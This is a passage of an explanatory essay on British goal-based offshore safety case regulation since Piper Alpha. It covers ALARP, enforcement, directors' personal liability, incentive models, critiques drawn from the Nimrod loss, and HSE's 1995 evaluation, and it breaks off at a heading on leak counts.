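# Do goal-based safety case regimes change what high-hazard operators do when directors are not personally accountable?

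## What is a goal-based safety case regime, and what does it ask of directors?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Under a safety case regime, a company may run a dangerous installation, such as an oil platform, only after a regulator has accepted its safety case. The regime is called "goal-based" because the law sets the aim of controlling the risk of a major accident and lets the company choose how to meet it. Britain has regulated offshore oil and gas this way since the 1990s, and researchers have proposed safety cases for developers of advanced AI. The regime relies heavily on self-assessment, in which the operator documents its own judgement of its risks and its compliance with the law. People disagree about how much self-assessment changes what happens on the installation, especially where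 the directors who set budgets and priorities face few personal consequences.

The British regime grew out of the loss of Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform. Explosion and fire destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, published his report on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The government told Parliament that day that operators should submit safety cases for existing platforms as urgently as practicable, and that no new platform should start work until the regulator had accepted its case (Hansard, 1990). Cullen also wanted a single safety regulator for the industry. In April 1991 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over offshore safety from the Departments of Energy and Transport.

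The 1992 Regulations put the central recommendation into law. They took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation on the British continental shelf without an accepted safety case. The 2005 Regulations replaced them in April 2006. Most of the industry now works under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), which implement a European directive and include serious environmental damage among the major accidents an operator must guard against. Since 6 April 2026, companies that store carbon dioxide or make hydrogen offshore have also needed safety cases, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*.

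### Why a safety case is a management rule

Despite the name, the law in a goal-based regime mostly doesn't require a result. The clearest explanation is in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The report classifies safety rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and whether they address one contributor to the danger (micro) or the danger as a whole (macro). The table illustrates the four resulting types with the committee's own examples.

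| | Means: what the company must do | Ends: what the company must achieve or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro: one contributor to the danger** | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| **Macro: the danger as a whole** | Analyse the risks; establish and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

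The National Academies chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which develops this scheme, lists both "safety case regulation" and "goal-based regulation" as macro-means. Under a safety case regime, a company must study the whole installation, decide how to control its dangers, write this down and act on it. A company that does all of this and still has an explosion has not necessarily broken the safety case rules, but running a platform for a year without an accepted case breaks them even if nobody gets hurt.

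Regulators accept this because catastrophes are so rare that a few years without one is little evidence of how risky an operator is, and a rule that set a permitted rate of disasters would be nearly impossible to enforce. The causes also tend to be particular to one site, which the operator knows far better than any official. Management rules therefore rest on what the National Academies call a presumption that steady attention to emerging risks should make disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove the reduction. The committee added the condition that the regulator must be able to enforce the rule and the company must be able to carry out the analysis. Enforcement requires experts who can judge whether a management plan is sound and whether anyone follows it, which is harder than checking that a valve is there.

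British law combines the safety case with other requirements. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives employers a general duty to protect people from harm so far as is reasonably practicable. In the American scheme, this duty is closest to macro-ends. Other offshore regulations cover fire, evacuation and well design. In the safety case, the operator argues that it will meet all these requirements together.

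### How an operator makes its case

The legal duty falls on the "duty holder". For a production platform this is the operator, and for a mobile drilling rig it is the owner. Work on a new production platform begins well before the safety case itself. While the operator can still change the design, it sends the authorities a design notification, and they reply with comments for it to take into account. (Under the 2015 Regulations the "competent authority" is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State.)

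The operator must then identify every hazard that could cause a major accident. The legal definition of a major accident covers fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and escapes of dangerous substances that kill or seriously injure people, or could well do so. It also covers structural failure and any other work event that kills or seriously injures five or more people. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, asks for a systematic search, normally involving the workforce, that covers the initiating events and the sequences of failures that follow. The operator then estimates how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. It lists further measures that might reduce the risk, works out how much each would help, and explains which ones it will adopt.

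That last choice depends on what "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) means, which the courts have defined. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the then head of HSE's offshore division, describes it as weighing the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. The operator may leave a measure out only when these burdens are so disproportionate to the risk that it would be unreasonable to expect the operator to bear them, and the operator must prove that they are.

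Let C be the cost of a measure and B the money value of the harm it would prevent. Under ordinary cost–benefit analysis, an operator rejects the measure when C > B. Under ALARP, the operator may reject it only when C > k × B, where k is greater than 1 but no statute sets its value.

As an invented example, suppose a platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 20 people. A new firewall would halve that chance, and the platform has 20 years left to run. The wall would then prevent an expected 0.02 deaths, which at £2 million a life is worth £40,000. If the wall costs £100,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the operator would struggle to argue that two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, so it probably has to build the wall. If the operator's engineers instead put the yearly chance of the fire at 1 in 100,000, the benefit drops to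 £4,000, the cost is 25 times as large, and the operator has a respectable argument for doing nothing. Both estimates may be honest, but the operator makes them, and whether it has to build the wall depends on them.

HSE tries to limit how far operators can rely on such calculations. Barrell warned in 1992 that numerical risk assessment should never be applied mechanically or replace engineering judgement, and the 2005 Regulations dropped the specific requirements for it. In its ALARP guidance, HSE (2025) requires the operator to adopt every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, and does not accept a less protective one merely because it is much cheaper. Good practice also changes, so a measure that was too expensive when the platform was new may become reasonably practicable later.

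The 2005 Regulations also changed what a safety case must demonstrate. Under the 1992 Regulations, it had to demonstrate that the operator had reduced risks to ALARP. Since 2006, it has had to demonstrate that the operator will comply with the relevant health and safety law. That law already includes the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE told the industry that the change did not lower the standard.

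### What acceptance means

The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before it plans to start operating, and the owner of a drilling rig at least three months before the rig moves into position, unless the authority agrees to a shorter period. Neither installation may operate until the authority accepts its safety case.

*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance note for its own inspectors, states that accepting a safety case is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the ...". HSE takes "demonstrate" to mean "show" rather than "prove", so information that is sound on its face should normally be enough. Nobody checks the case against the platform at this stage ("no verification is involved"), which is why HSE regards an intentionally misleading case as a serious breach. HSE can accept a case that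 reveals breaches of the law, provided it contains an improvement plan for each one.

HSE's assessors can refuse to accept a safety case if the management system it describes is unlikely to secure compliance, if the audit arrangements are unlikely to work, or if errors in the risk assessment undermine the decisions based on it. They can also reject it if further measures are reasonably practicable, which lets them contest the operator's ALARP argument directly.

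Formal acceptance went beyond what British law required on land at the time, and it drew objections when HSE consulted the industry. Barrell answered that a chemical works on land only had to supply information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate something, and it made no sense to require a demonstration without judging it. He added that offshore workers deserved the extra assurance because they are isolated and exposed. I think his defence holds for acceptance as a test of the argument, but the platform itself has to be tested some other way.

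### After acceptance

Once the authority has accepted a case, the duty holder must follow the procedures in it that affect health, safety or the environment. This duty gives the case its force from day to day, but operators don't always meet it. An information sheet from HSE (2025) lists failure to comply with an installation's own safety case as a problem, particularly late in the installation's life.

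Two kinds of outsider examine the installation itself. One is the verifier, an independent and competent person who examines the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for, and must be independent enough of the management system to stay objective. But the duty holder sets the criteria for choosing the verifier and receives the verifier's reports of faults. The verifier has no duties under the regulations, so HSE takes action against the duty holder if the verification scheme is defective.

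The other outsider is the government inspector, who checks only a sample of an operator's work. HSE's guide to inspecting for loss of containment (escapes of oil, gas and other process fluids) is more than a hundred pages long and covers topics including performance monitoring, safety culture, and the upkeep of small tubing and flexible hoses.

The duty holder must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send the authority a summary. The authority must accept any revision that makes a material change, and it can order a review or revision at any time. When an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must reduce that risk to ALARP, stop the activity if necessary, and tell the authority within 24 hours of taking these measures.

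### The enforcement ladder

HSE inspectors can respond to a breach with increasingly severe measures. They often start with advice, in person or by letter, which is not a legal order. An improvement notice legally requires the company to fix a breach by a set date, and operation continues in the meantime. A prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious personal injury until the company has dealt with the danger, and the inspector can make it take effect immediately. The most severe measure is prosecution, which can lead to fines for companies and fines or imprisonment for individuals.

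The 2015 Regulations add a sanction that ordinary workplaces don't face, the loss of permission to operate. If the authority orders a revision and finds the operator's response unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must stop operating until the authority lifts the suspension. It can also forbid operation if it concludes that the measures proposed in a safety case would not meet the law. A producing platform loses a great deal of revenue each day it is shut down, so in principle this is a heavy threat.

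In practice HSE's starting points are milder. Its inspectors use the Enforcement Management Model to choose a response, and for most breaches they work from the gap between the risk they find and the risk the law allows. HSE's guidance on the 2005 Regulations gives an improvement notice as the initial expectation even for running an installation with no accepted safety case, which is the act the regime exists to forbid. Inspectors should then take wider factors into account and consider prosecution. An operator that submits a case late or incomplete commits an offence only if it operates without acceptance.

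### Where directors stand

Nearly every duty described so far falls on the duty holder, which is almost always a company. The 2015 Regulations require a corporate duty holder to write a major accident prevention policy that sets out how its officers, defined as its directors and company secretary, will put the arrangements for controlling major accident risk into effect. The duty to write and implement this policy falls on the company, so the company is in breach if the officers do nothing. Whether a director is also liable depends on the general law.

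Legal systems differ on this. Suppose a board never asks to see the audits of its platform, which show that crews have stopped following the safety case. Nobody has been hurt yet.

Where directors have no personal duty, only the company can be prosecuted, though board members may lose their jobs or bonuses. One British offence works this way. HSE's *Legislation* explains that the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies where someone dies and failings by senior management are a substantial element in a gross breach of the duty of care. The organisation is fined, even though its guilt depends on how its managers behaved.

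British directors face derivative liability for health and safety offences in general, meaning that their liability derives from an offence by the company. Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, prosecutors can charge a director, manager, secretary or similar officer if the company committed an offence with that person's consent or connivance, or if the offence is attributable to that person's neglect. The company in the example committed an offence by breaking its duty to follow the safety case, even if no accident resulted. The prosecutor would still have to show that the offence was attributable to a particular director's neglect. According to HSE, courts have held that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they never learn of the circumstances that would oblige them to act.

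A convicted director faces a fine or imprisonment, and the court can also disqualify them, without further investigation, from managing companies. A director whose own gross negligence caused a death can be charged with manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

Australian and New Zealand workplace law goes further and gives directors a positive duty. Section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act 2011 and section 44 of New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 require officers, including directors, to exercise due diligence to ensure that the business complies. They must keep their knowledge up to date, understand the hazards of the operation, and check that the company has the resources and processes to control them and actually uses them. The board that never looked at its audits has probably broken this duty already. A prosecutor can begin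 with what the directors did and failed to do, and under the Australian Act a court can convict an officer whether or not the company has been convicted.

A British director can go to prison over an offshore safety offence, so the phrase "when directors are not personally accountable" has to describe a matter of degree. But the law does not impose a personal duty that a director can breach while the company stays within the law. How much the existing threat of prosecution influences a board depends on how often prosecutors bring such cases and how hard it is to prove neglect in a large company, where many people share responsibility.

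Australia is an imperfect comparison because its offshore safety cases and its positive duty on directors mostly apply to different workplaces. Petroleum facilities in Commonwealth waters come under a separate statute, the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act 2006, which has its own safety duties and regulator. Evidence about directors from Australian factories and building sites therefore comes from workplaces that mostly have no safety case.

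Norway has a large offshore industry but no formal safety case. Companies there must run management systems that identify and control their risks, and must get the regulator's consent before certain steps, such as drilling an exploration well or starting up a new platform. The regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), decides from the application whether it has confidence in the company to go ahead. Norwegian law also allows courts to punish individuals for some breaches of its working environment rules, so managers there are not wholly free of personal accountability either.

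The Norwegian requirements are also macro-means in the American scheme, and they rely on the company's own assessment about as heavily as the British ones do. Several of the same oil companies work in both countries' waters, with similar equipment and in similar weather, so Norwegian experience is a fair guide to what self-assessment, audits and orders achieve offshore. It can't isolate what a formal decision to accept a safety case would add.

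## Why should a safety case change what an operator does?

Britain and Norway both leave oil companies to assess their own hazards and decide how to control them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when governments should rely on companies in this way. Its analysis covers any rule that requires companies to plan how to meet a public goal. The examples come from American food processing, chemical plants and pollution control, but the reasoning also applies to safety cases.

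Rules that prescribe equipment work well when firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. Rules that set a result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, work well when the regulator can measure that result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer find a strong case for planning rules where firms differ too much for a common equipment rule and results are too hard to measure.

Offshore oil meets both conditions, since disasters are too rare to measure performance by and the installations vary a great deal. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, lists floating drilling rigs, platforms on steel legs and floating vessels that produce and store oil, and adds that even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. (Wilkinson helped regulate the North Sea for HSE in the 1990s and later became a consultant.)

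A planning rule is meant to use what the operator knows about its own platform. But the operator has little reason of its own to spend money on benefits to other people, or to tell the regulator what it knows. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hazards only an insider could find may also be the easiest for an insider to keep quiet about.

### How a safety case is meant to work

A safety case could change an operator's behaviour by making it look for hazards and commit itself in writing, and by giving inspectors something to hold it to.

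Looking for hazards costs money, and managers who expect to find nothing worthwhile won't do it. A legal duty to search removes that choice, and some of the problems found will be worth fixing for the company's own sake. Some offshore evidence supports this. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations improved how hazards were identified and controlled. In some cases, the assessment was the first time an organisation had thought about its operations in such a structured way. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, so its findings are mostly about what people in the industry believed.

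Writing a plan may also make a firm more likely to carry it out, because managers tend to find their own rules more reasonable than the government's. A Massachusetts law that comes close to isolating this effect requires firms to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but not to follow the plan. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities nevertheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging but weak evidence for offshore safety. The firms were reporting on themselves, and the figure includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects. The state also designed the exercise to find reductions that would make economic sense for the firm, whereas protection against an unlikely fire seldom appears to save money.

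The third mechanism matters most where the first two fail. Without a safety case, an inspector on a platform has to argue about what is "reasonably practicable". If the operator has written in its case that crews test the gas detectors every month, the inspector can ask for the test records. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, say that after acceptance the regulator can comment only on material changes and on departures from the operator's own case. This understates the regulator's powers, since the regulator can order a revision at any time, but much of the later supervision does depend on what the operator wrote.

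An operator that expects inspectors to hold it to every promise has a reason to promise less, and perhaps to look less hard for improvements. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that sees a 10% chance that a planning study will find a change worth $1 million to the firm. The firm will pay for the study if it costs less than its expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will find a change that would help only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do it.

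So a regulator that enforces plans also has to make planning compulsory and judge whether the firm planned properly. The British offshore regime does both, at least on paper. Coglianese and Lazer think that early involvement by a regulator, such as HSE's assessment before operation starts, can discourage firms from treating planning as a formality.

American fish processors had no such approval stage. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration began requiring them to write and follow food safety plans, most still had plans that broke its rules. The agency's inspectors visited once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits that line wasn't running, so they could check only the paperwork.

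### When repair pays

Coglianese and Lazer also give a simple model of a firm's decision. Once the firm has made its plan, it compares the payoff from carrying it out, M, with the penalty it expects for leaving it undone, P2. It will carry out the plan if M is greater than minus P2, so it will accept a loss on the work if the expected penalty is larger.

For a repair on a platform, let S be what the operator saves each year by putting the work off. Let p be the extra yearly chance of an accident that the fault creates, and L what the accident would cost the company. Let q be the yearly chance that the regulator penalises the delay, and F the size of the penalty. The payoff from repairing is then p × L − S, and the operator repairs now if:

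S < p × L + q × F

In this invented example, putting off a repair saves an operator £240,000 a year, and an accident would cost it £2 billion. The table shows how the operator's decision changes with its estimate of the risk and the sanction it expects.

| | Saving from a year's delay | Expected accident loss | Expected sanction | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator puts the extra risk at 1 in 5,000 a year | £240,000 | £400,000 | none needed | Repair |
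| It halves its estimate to 1 in 10,000 and expects trivial sanctions | £240,000 | £200,000 | £1,000 | Delay |
| It keeps the lower estimate but faces a 5% chance of a £1 million fine | £240,000 | £200,000 | £50,000 | Repair |

As with the firewall, both risk estimates may be honest, but the company gains £39,000 a year by believing the lower one. The fine in the third row is tiny beside a £2 billion accident, but it changes the decision because the choice is close and because the fine depends on whether an inspector finds the fault and acts on it, not on the operator's estimate of the accident risk. If the delay saved £400,000 a year, the same fine would not change the decision.

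An improvement notice affects this calculation less than a fine does, because it only requires a repair the operator would have to make anyway. An operator that expects nothing worse than a notice can keep the savings until an inspector comes, then do the work by the deadline. That strategy fails only if inspectors come often or the notice has other consequences, such as bad publicity or a harder time with the regulator. Only studies of real inspections and fines can show how much these incentives affect what operators do.

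L covers only what the company would lose. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the operator in the example had only £1 billion to lose, a 1 in 5,000 risk would cost it an expected £200,000 a year, and delay would pay even with an honest estimate. The rest of the damage would fall on workers, their families and the public.

### Why a director may choose differently

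So far we have treated the company as a single decision-maker. In practice a director or senior manager makes the decision, and that person's interests can differ from the company's.

In the first row of the table, repair saves the company an expected £160,000 a year. If the director in charge earns a bonus of 2% of any cost savings, delaying the repair adds £4,800 a year to the director's pay. If an accident would cost the director £3 million in lost pay and prospects, the expected loss at odds of 1 in 5,000 is £600 a year. The director therefore does better by delaying, even if the figures are accurate and the director has no wish to deceive anyone.

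Short tenure can widen the gap because corrosion gets worse with time. A director who expects to leave in three years benefits from the savings now and leaves most of the danger to a successor. Fining the company doesn't necessarily help, since the shareholders pay the fine and directors don't normally have to pay the company's debts themselves. The fine affects a director only if the board cuts their bonus or dismisses them.

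Personal liability adds a cost that the director can't pass on. If delaying the repair brought a 1% yearly chance of a conviction that the director would pay £500,000 to avoid, the expected cost would be £5,000. Added to the £600, this exceeds the bonus, so repair becomes the better choice for the director too. A positive duty should strengthen the effect if it makes a conviction more likely.

This theoretical case for personal liability leaves a lot out. Most directors care whether people die, regardless of their contracts. A board could also fix much of the problem by tying bonuses to the condition of the safety equipment. And liability might backfire if directors responded by wanting fewer hazards on record, for the same reason the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's example preferred not to pay for the study. We need evidence to tell whether real directors respond as the arithmetic implies.

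### The trouble with arguing that something is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases for offshore drilling in American waters. After studying the idea, she argued against it in a 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She later summarised her objections on an engineers' mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

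Leveson's central objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a platform is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. A reviewer who reads the finished argument for safety is open to the same bias. Leveson judged most of the published safety cases she had seen to be incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

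If they are right, the form of the document lowers the risk estimate, so the operator in the second row of the table could halve its estimate even without a motive. The operator also has a financial incentive to lower it.

Leveson also doubts that reviewers can correct the problem, because they have to judge whatever kind of argument the applicant chooses to make. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the results were reasonable, and he had no answer. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents. She also reports that some of the American companies promoting safety cases seemed to see them as a way around existing detailed standards.

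### The Nimrod safety case

The worst example on record is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

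The aircraft had a safety case that was less than two years old. The Ministry of Defence had paid the original manufacturers more than £400,000 to write it, and the work took four years. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks it listed, including the one that destroyed XV230, were still open or without proper mitigation.

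The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. This is close to pure confirmation bias. The review described the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still going on, as a missed wake-up call. Incentives also mattered, even without shareholders or bonuses. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget if they wanted to get ahead.

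Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the procedure for producing a safety case more than its contents.

Civilian railways had already had some of these problems. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report led Britain to require offshore safety cases, also chaired the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave recounts that a senior railway inspector told that inquiry it was "completely ineffective" to have outside consultants write safety cases, and that another witness complained of auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

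Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He concluded that a careful Nimrod safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended that the armed forces write their cases in-house, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major part, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

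The Nimrod story applies only partly offshore. The ministry commissioned the safety case for its own aircraft, and Britain set up a dedicated military aviation regulator only in 2010, after the review had recommended one. A North Sea operator has to satisfy an outside body that can reject its case. But the Nimrod case was written for an old aircraft that had worked for decades, and British offshore operators faced a similar task in the early 1990s, when they had to write the first cases for platforms already in production.

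### Box-ticking, and the case for the defence

Engineers inside the British offshore regime also criticise it. Thompson and Taylor, consultants with ERM in Aberdeen, describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that are little use to anyone except a regulator or a safety specialist. Lord Cullen meant the safety case to challenge how a company designed and ran its platform, but Thompson and Taylor report a growing perception that operators now write it to satisfy the rules. They call this practice ill-advised at best and dangerous at worst. The number of safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

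Thompson and Taylor trace much of the length of safety cases to HSE's own reviewers. A safety case has to be self-contained, so it must include enough detail for specialists in subjects from corrosion to electrical systems. It must also cover legal requirements on room temperature, washbasins and lavatories, which have little to do with explosions. Their paper reports impressions rather than measurements, but it points to a real conflict between the purposes of a safety case, because more detail gives inspectors more to hold the operator to but makes the document harder for the crew to use. They want to keep the regime and suggest a shorter, "light" version for the workforce.

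Wilkinson, in the fullest reply to Leveson, accepts that confirmation bias is a serious problem and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much weight on a regulator who challenges the case rigorously. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, which he regards as a badly flawed model. He also thinks prescriptive rules have the same problem, because they rest on the assumption that whoever follows them will be safe.

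Wilkinson's answer on bias depends on how good the regulator is, as Leveson's story about the probability calculations shows. Other defenders would build the challenge into the document. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want the people who write a case to search vigorously for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one. This should help an honest author, but it does less about an author whose employer saves money when the search finds fewer defeaters.

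Leveson has also pointed to industries with excellent safety records and no safety cases, such as civil aviation and the American navy's submarine programme. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules are practical for the submarines because a single organisation runs them and there are only a few classes. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions support him, and his point partly applies to aviation, where many airlines fly the same few models. This explains why those industries can do without safety cases, but it is not evidence that safety cases work offshore.

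Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who develop safety case methods, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak and that confirmation bias is one of the credible objections. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the case once the design is finished. They argue that the field lacks a tested account of how a safety case changes what people do. Research on this might find, to take one of their examples, that a safety case has an effect only when the people writing it expect a regulator to review it rigorously, which would be consistent with the incentive condition.

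Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, took a middle position in his reply to Leveson on the same mailing list. He saw no reason why safety cases, done properly, shouldn't be better than prescriptive rules, but he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently did them properly. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone always drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he has to stop calling it a safe car.

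## Did dangerous events become rarer under safety case regimes?

No British platform has suffered a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory. Because such disasters are rare, this is only weak evidence that the regime works.

A hypothetical example shows how weak a disaster-free record is as evidence that a regime cut the risk. Suppose an industry has 100 installations, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster in any year. Over 30 years, or 3,000 installation-years, we would expect 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6 disasters. If disasters happen independently of each other, the chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. The table compares this with the chance if a new regime had cut the risk.

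| Yearly risk per installation | Expected disasters in 30 years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (the regime did nothing) | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 (it halved the risk) | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 50,000 (it cut the risk by 90%) | 0.06 | 94% |

If someone initially thinks it equally likely that the regime halved the risk of disaster or had no effect, 30 years without a disaster should raise their estimate of the chance that it halved the risk from 50% to only 57%. If the alternatives were a 90% cut and no effect, the estimate for the cut would rise to only 63%. At the old level of risk, it would take about 150 years for the chance of having had no disasters to fall to 5%. A single disaster would also be weak evidence, because an industry that had halved its risk would still have a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years.

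Researchers therefore have to rely on evidence other than disasters. They have used operators' own risk calculations, counts of oil and gas leaks, and the opinions of people in the industry.

### The 70% estimate

HSE had planned to evaluate the 1992 Regulations in 1997 or 1998. Its parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, was disappointed at the wait, so HSE produced the interim evaluation in 1995, before the deadline for having safety cases accepted.

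For the risk part of the evaluation, HSE picked 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after each operator's planned improvements. About 2,250 people worked on these installations, roughly 8% of the offshore workforce. From the operators' combined estimates, HSE calculated that accidents would kill 4 people a year before the improvements and 1.19 a year after them, a fall of about 70%.

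This figure was a forecast, made when much of the work was unfinished and nobody had yet observed fewer deaths. But Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, presented it as a reduction already achieved, reporting that the evaluation estimated the safety case regime had reduced average individual risk by about 70%. Baily was an HSE inspector, but his summary left out HSE's warning that the reduction probably had several causes.

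Three first-generation platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted fall. All three were being substantially modified, partly for commercial reasons. HSE's published figures imply that expected deaths on the other ten installations would fall by a little over half. Even on the newest platform, which started production in 1993, the operator planned to cut individual risk by 60%. Its designers probably worked while the government was developing the regulations, so they might have been expected to find the worthwhile improvements already. The planned cut is therefore modest evidence that preparing a safety case can reveal improvements that designers missed.

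HSE argued that many of the errors in such calculations cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If an operator estimates that every leak is twice as likely as it really is, both totals double and the percentage fall stays the same. But errors about the improvements themselves don't cancel. If an operator overestimates how well a new firewall will work, only the "after" figure is too low. Operators also had a reason to be optimistic, because they needed HSE to accept their safety cases. The figures show that operators had found improvements and expected large benefits from them. Finding out whether the improvements worked would have required checking what later happened on the platforms.

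### What the money bought

For the same evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University estimated that the industry had spent or committed £2.3–2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha between 1988 and the end of 1995. They attributed £1.2–1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, though many companies told them this share was hard to separate from the rest.

HSE's economists had expected the regulations to bring benefits of £2.6–4.6 billion over 15 years. They attributed only £1.1 billion of this to a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest to better safety management and fewer ordinary accidents. On these forecasts, avoided catastrophes alone would not have covered the cost of the regulations, which the economists put at £1.55–2.4 billion. By 1995, companies could put a money value on very few benefits, although all of them said the benefits were considerable.

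The Aberdeen team also asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management systems. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced them, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen Report. These answers are hard to interpret because the report itself had recommended safety cases, so a company that followed its advice early may have been preparing for the law. Some major engineering changes had other causes. For example, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, three years before the safety case regulations.

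Of the 1,102 workers who returned questionnaires, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks now that every installation had to have an accepted safety case. More than 80% thought that managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988. But almost a quarter believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so some of the workers' confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding of who did the checking.

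### 225 accepted, none refused

By the deadline of 30 November 1995, HSE had assessed and accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations. According to Baily, it refused none. It had accepted only 89 by the end of March, so it accepted the other 136 in the next eight months.

A regulator that never refuses a safety case may be accepting inadequate ones, or it may be securing the changes it wants before the final decision. The evidence partly supports both explanations. HSE's assessors raised serious concerns in formal "issue notes". By March 1995 they had sent 13 on matters that an operator had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 on matters that might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of safety cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements in engineering or management. Operators closed the rest by clarifying their argument or supplying more information.

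Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating production platform after HSE raised the possibility that the whole mooring system could fail. Another agreed to shield the routes to its lifeboats from heat. HSE put the cost of the major changes at between £10,000 and £8 million each. One drilling rig owner had failed to show that the risks were tolerable and wouldn't commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The count of zero refusals doesn't reflect this withdrawal.

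HSE also thought that operators fixed problems before submitting anything because they expected its scrutiny. This is plausible, and would mean that the issue notes capture only part of HSE's influence, but HSE acknowledged that it couldn't easily measure the effect.

The larger uncertainty is whether operators made the improvements they had promised. The 70% forecast assumed that they would carry out the plans in their safety cases, or something equally good. HSE accepted many cases on condition that the operator would carry out a programme of improvements later. Less than a year after the deadline, Baily wrote that the industry was critically reviewing some of these measures. Market conditions had changed, and oil companies were running a joint campaign to cut costs, known as CRINE. They argued that they could achieve the same safety aims by other means, and HSE's inspectors had to judge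 their complex technical arguments.

### Counting leaks instead of disasters

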